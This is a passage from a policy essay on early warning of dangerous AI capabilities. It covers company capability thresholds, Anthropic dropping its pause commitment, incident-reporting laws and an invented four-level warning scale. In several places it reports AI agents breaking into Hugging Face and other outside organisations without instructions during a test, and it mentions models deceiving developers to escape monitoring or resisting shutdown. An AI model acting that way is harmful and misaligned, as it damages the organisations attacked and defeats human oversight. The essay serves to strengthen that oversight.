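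AI companies sell the models they warn about. Announcing that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it, while admitting that it is unsafe may delay its sale, so officials have some reason to distrust a developer's alarm as well as its reassurance. Intelligence services aren't disinterested either, since they have budgets to defend, but their income does not depend on releasing the thing they warn about. Independent testers are the obvious remedy, and British ministers had the AI Security Institute in that role when they wrote to businesses about Mythos.

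A specific warning about AI may leave too little time to pass a new law. Norway's Security Act took years, while AI models improve within months. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that by level 4, dangerous systems may already be in wide use, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. Rival models shorten the time further. *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that soon after President Trump's order in June, companies were using Chinese models with abilities like those of Mythos. Anthropic could keep Mythos from the public but had no control over these models, which users can run and modify on their own computers.

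A detailed warning can be dangerous. Agencies usually keep the details of a terrorist threat secret to protect their sources. A precise warning about a model's cyber abilities might describe software weaknesses that nobody has fixed, which would be very useful to an attacker. The natural solution is to give the details only to people who can fix the weaknesses and to tell everyone else to install updates quickly. But the list of recipients must not be too short. In 1941, the navy's restrictions left the army in Hawaii without information it needed.

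### Company thresholds as triggers

The closest counterpart to an agreed trigger is a capability threshold. A company says in advance that it will take certain precautions, or stop, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Supporters call these if-then commitments. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks in 2025, though most of these measures were still voluntary.

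The thresholds can be hard to apply. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level for cyber risk by finding and exploiting unknown weaknesses "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, important systems without human help. After the breach at Hugging Face, one expert told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the agents had crossed this threshold, because they had worked independently for a weekend and combined several unknown weaknesses. Another expert said the wording was open to dispute. OpenAI did not directly say whether the threshold had been crossed, and promised a technical report after its review.

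Clearer wording would help, but measurement is also a problem. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, says that benchmarks often miss important abilities and are hard to translate into a level of risk. That makes it even harder to draw a clear red line. The Federation of American Scientists proposes signposts such as the ability to automate research or to work alone for long periods. These sound more relevant than exam scores, but somebody would still have to set thresholds for how much research an AI can automate and how long it can work alone.

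Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* originally contained the best-known trigger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, from 2023, defined levels of model ability and the precautions each required. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those precautions in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped that promise. Firstpost quotes the company as saying it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", and reports that it blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

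Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do, so a company that paused alone would fall behind. In terms of the cost-loss rule, it was claiming that a pause by one company has a high cost and removes little of the risk. That may be true, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and could have foreseen the problem then. A reader of the original policy could reasonably have expected the company to consider it before making the promise.

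The new policy kept some other safeguards. It requires Anthropic to publish risk reports, and a revision in April let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, ask for outside reviews of them. Anthropic lists these changes on its website. The company could still slow down after dropping the promise, and it chose to do so in November, but officials and competitors could no longer predict from the policy when it would.

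### Duties to report incidents

Reports of AI incidents are the closest equivalent to tactical warning, although they usually arrive after the first damage. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues for a legal duty to report incidents involving models already in public use, so that a government agency can notice a threat and respond quickly. California, New York and the European Union have each created some kind of reporting duty.

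| Rule | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
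| European Union, AI Act | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay" |
| European Union, voluntary code of practice under the act | Providers that sign the code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California's law covers deaths or injuries from stolen model files or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophe. A catastrophe generally means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The breach at Hugging Face injured nobody and began in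 a test, so California's law probably did not require a report. The European category of a serious cybersecurity breach fits the event better, if it applies to a model not yet on the market.

Officials need reports of near misses to get early warning, and a law that bases reporting mostly on harm will miss many of them. *The Closing Window* proposes requiring companies to report their models' abilities and their stocks of computer hardware as well as incidents, and protecting employees who speak up. Companies might object that frequent reports would reveal trade secrets and overwhelm officials with trivial cases. A narrower duty, such as reporting only unauthorised access to outside systems, would cover the Hugging Face breach but not every failed test.

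### A general warning made usable

Mengesha and colleagues suggest imagining that a crisis happened today and asking who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for it, and what legal powers that agency would need to stop it. The following illustration does something similar for the general warning that "AI agents may soon carry out damaging cyberattacks without human direction". It relies on events up to September 2026, but the wording, the probability and the levels are invented.

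> **Judgement.** AI agents can already break into outside companies without instructions to do so, as OpenAI's did in July. There is about a one-in-five chance that, within a year, such an attack will interrupt electricity, payments or another essential service for more than a day. Confidence is low, because public tests provide little evidence of how agents perform against a well-defended network. The judgement assumes that such networks remain hard to penetrate and that developers can switch off the most capable models. **Responsible office.** The National Cyber Director, a White House official, decides within 24 hours of each indicator appearing whether to change the warning level, and records the reason if it stays the same.

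| Level | Indicator | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 4: conditions exist | None needed beyond the general warning | Repair known weaknesses faster, prepare essential services to run without their main computers, and name a contact for reports from developers |
| 3: possible | A developer cannot rule out its highest level of cyber risk, or a model defeats active defenders in an independent test | Government testers examine the model before release, and operators of essential services get early notice of weaknesses it finds |
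| 2: probable | An agent breaks into an outside organisation without instructions, or a similarly capable model becomes free to download | The developer suspends the kind of test or use involved until outsiders review it, and essential services add monitoring staff for 30 days |
| 1: imminent | An agent is attacking an essential service, or its developer cannot stop it | The developer or its computing supplier shuts the system down, and operators disconnect affected equipment |

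The level 4 measures would also help against ordinary hackers. In *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, an announcement from the US National Academies, Galvin (2026) lists better software, faster responses and more sharing of threat information. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that organisations strengthen their defences within months and that the federal government act as a clearinghouse for guidance. Trump's June order gave the Treasury the job of coordinating the search for software weaknesses. The illustration puts a White House official in charge instead, because responding to an attack on hospitals or power stations would need more than the Treasury's help.

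Backup systems are probably the most useful lasting measure, since they don't depend on knowing how an attacker gets in. Small Wars Journal recommends the US military's practice of planning four ways to communicate, each for use if the previous one fails. Its example is the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the East Coast. In 2021 hackers disrupted the company's billing, and the flow of fuel stopped, perhaps partly because the company had not planned well enough for manual operation.

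The events of 2026 would not have moved neatly up this scale. The Hugging Face breach in July met the indicator for level 2, and OpenAI's statement on Astra in August met the one for level 3. The responses therefore have to work in any order. The indicators also benefit from hindsight. Someone writing them in 2024 might have watched for criminals hiring AI agents and missed the danger from a company's own test.

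The weakest part is the shutdown at level 1. Unless Congress passes the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would have to rely on the company's cooperation or on emergency powers written for other purposes. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told Congress that the government should work out in advance what it would do in a loss-of-control scenario. Settling who can order a shutdown takes little effort beforehand but would be hard during an attack.

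### Can a threshold survive when it binds?

Critics of thresholds object that a company can rewrite them as soon as they become inconvenient, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI changed a rule in April 2025 that had barred it from releasing any model above "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable precautions, or even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. Ten months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded such commitments from any AI company were worthless. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework again, just as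 Astra seemed to be reaching the top threshold.

Frequent revision does not prove bad faith. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more between February and July 2026. At least one of the later versions strengthened outside review. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents its August changes as part of an effort to strengthen safeguards, and the company did restrict its work on Astra. A threshold based on early evidence will sometimes be wrong, and a company that could never correct it would face the first half of the evidence dilemma. Publishing the policy also had some value when Anthropic changed it, because outsiders could see exactly which promise the company had dropped.

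Mengesha and colleagues reply that governments should make developers' thresholds consistent, check whether a model has crossed one, and enforce the response if it has. Otherwise, they argue, pressure to keep up with rivals tends to defeat voluntary restraint. This addresses Anthropic's complaint, since a rule that binds every company removes the disadvantage of being the only one to stop. The rule helps less when rivals are foreign, unless their governments adopt similar rules.

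Governments also rewrite binding rules. Trump revoked the mandatory Biden-era scheme and weakened his own order before he signed it. Legislation is harder to change than a company policy or a president's order, which also makes its mistakes harder to correct. One compromise would be to let companies and regulators revise a threshold at any time, but apply a looser version only to models whose training has not yet begun. A developer could then fix a bad threshold, but could not exempt a model that had just crossed it.
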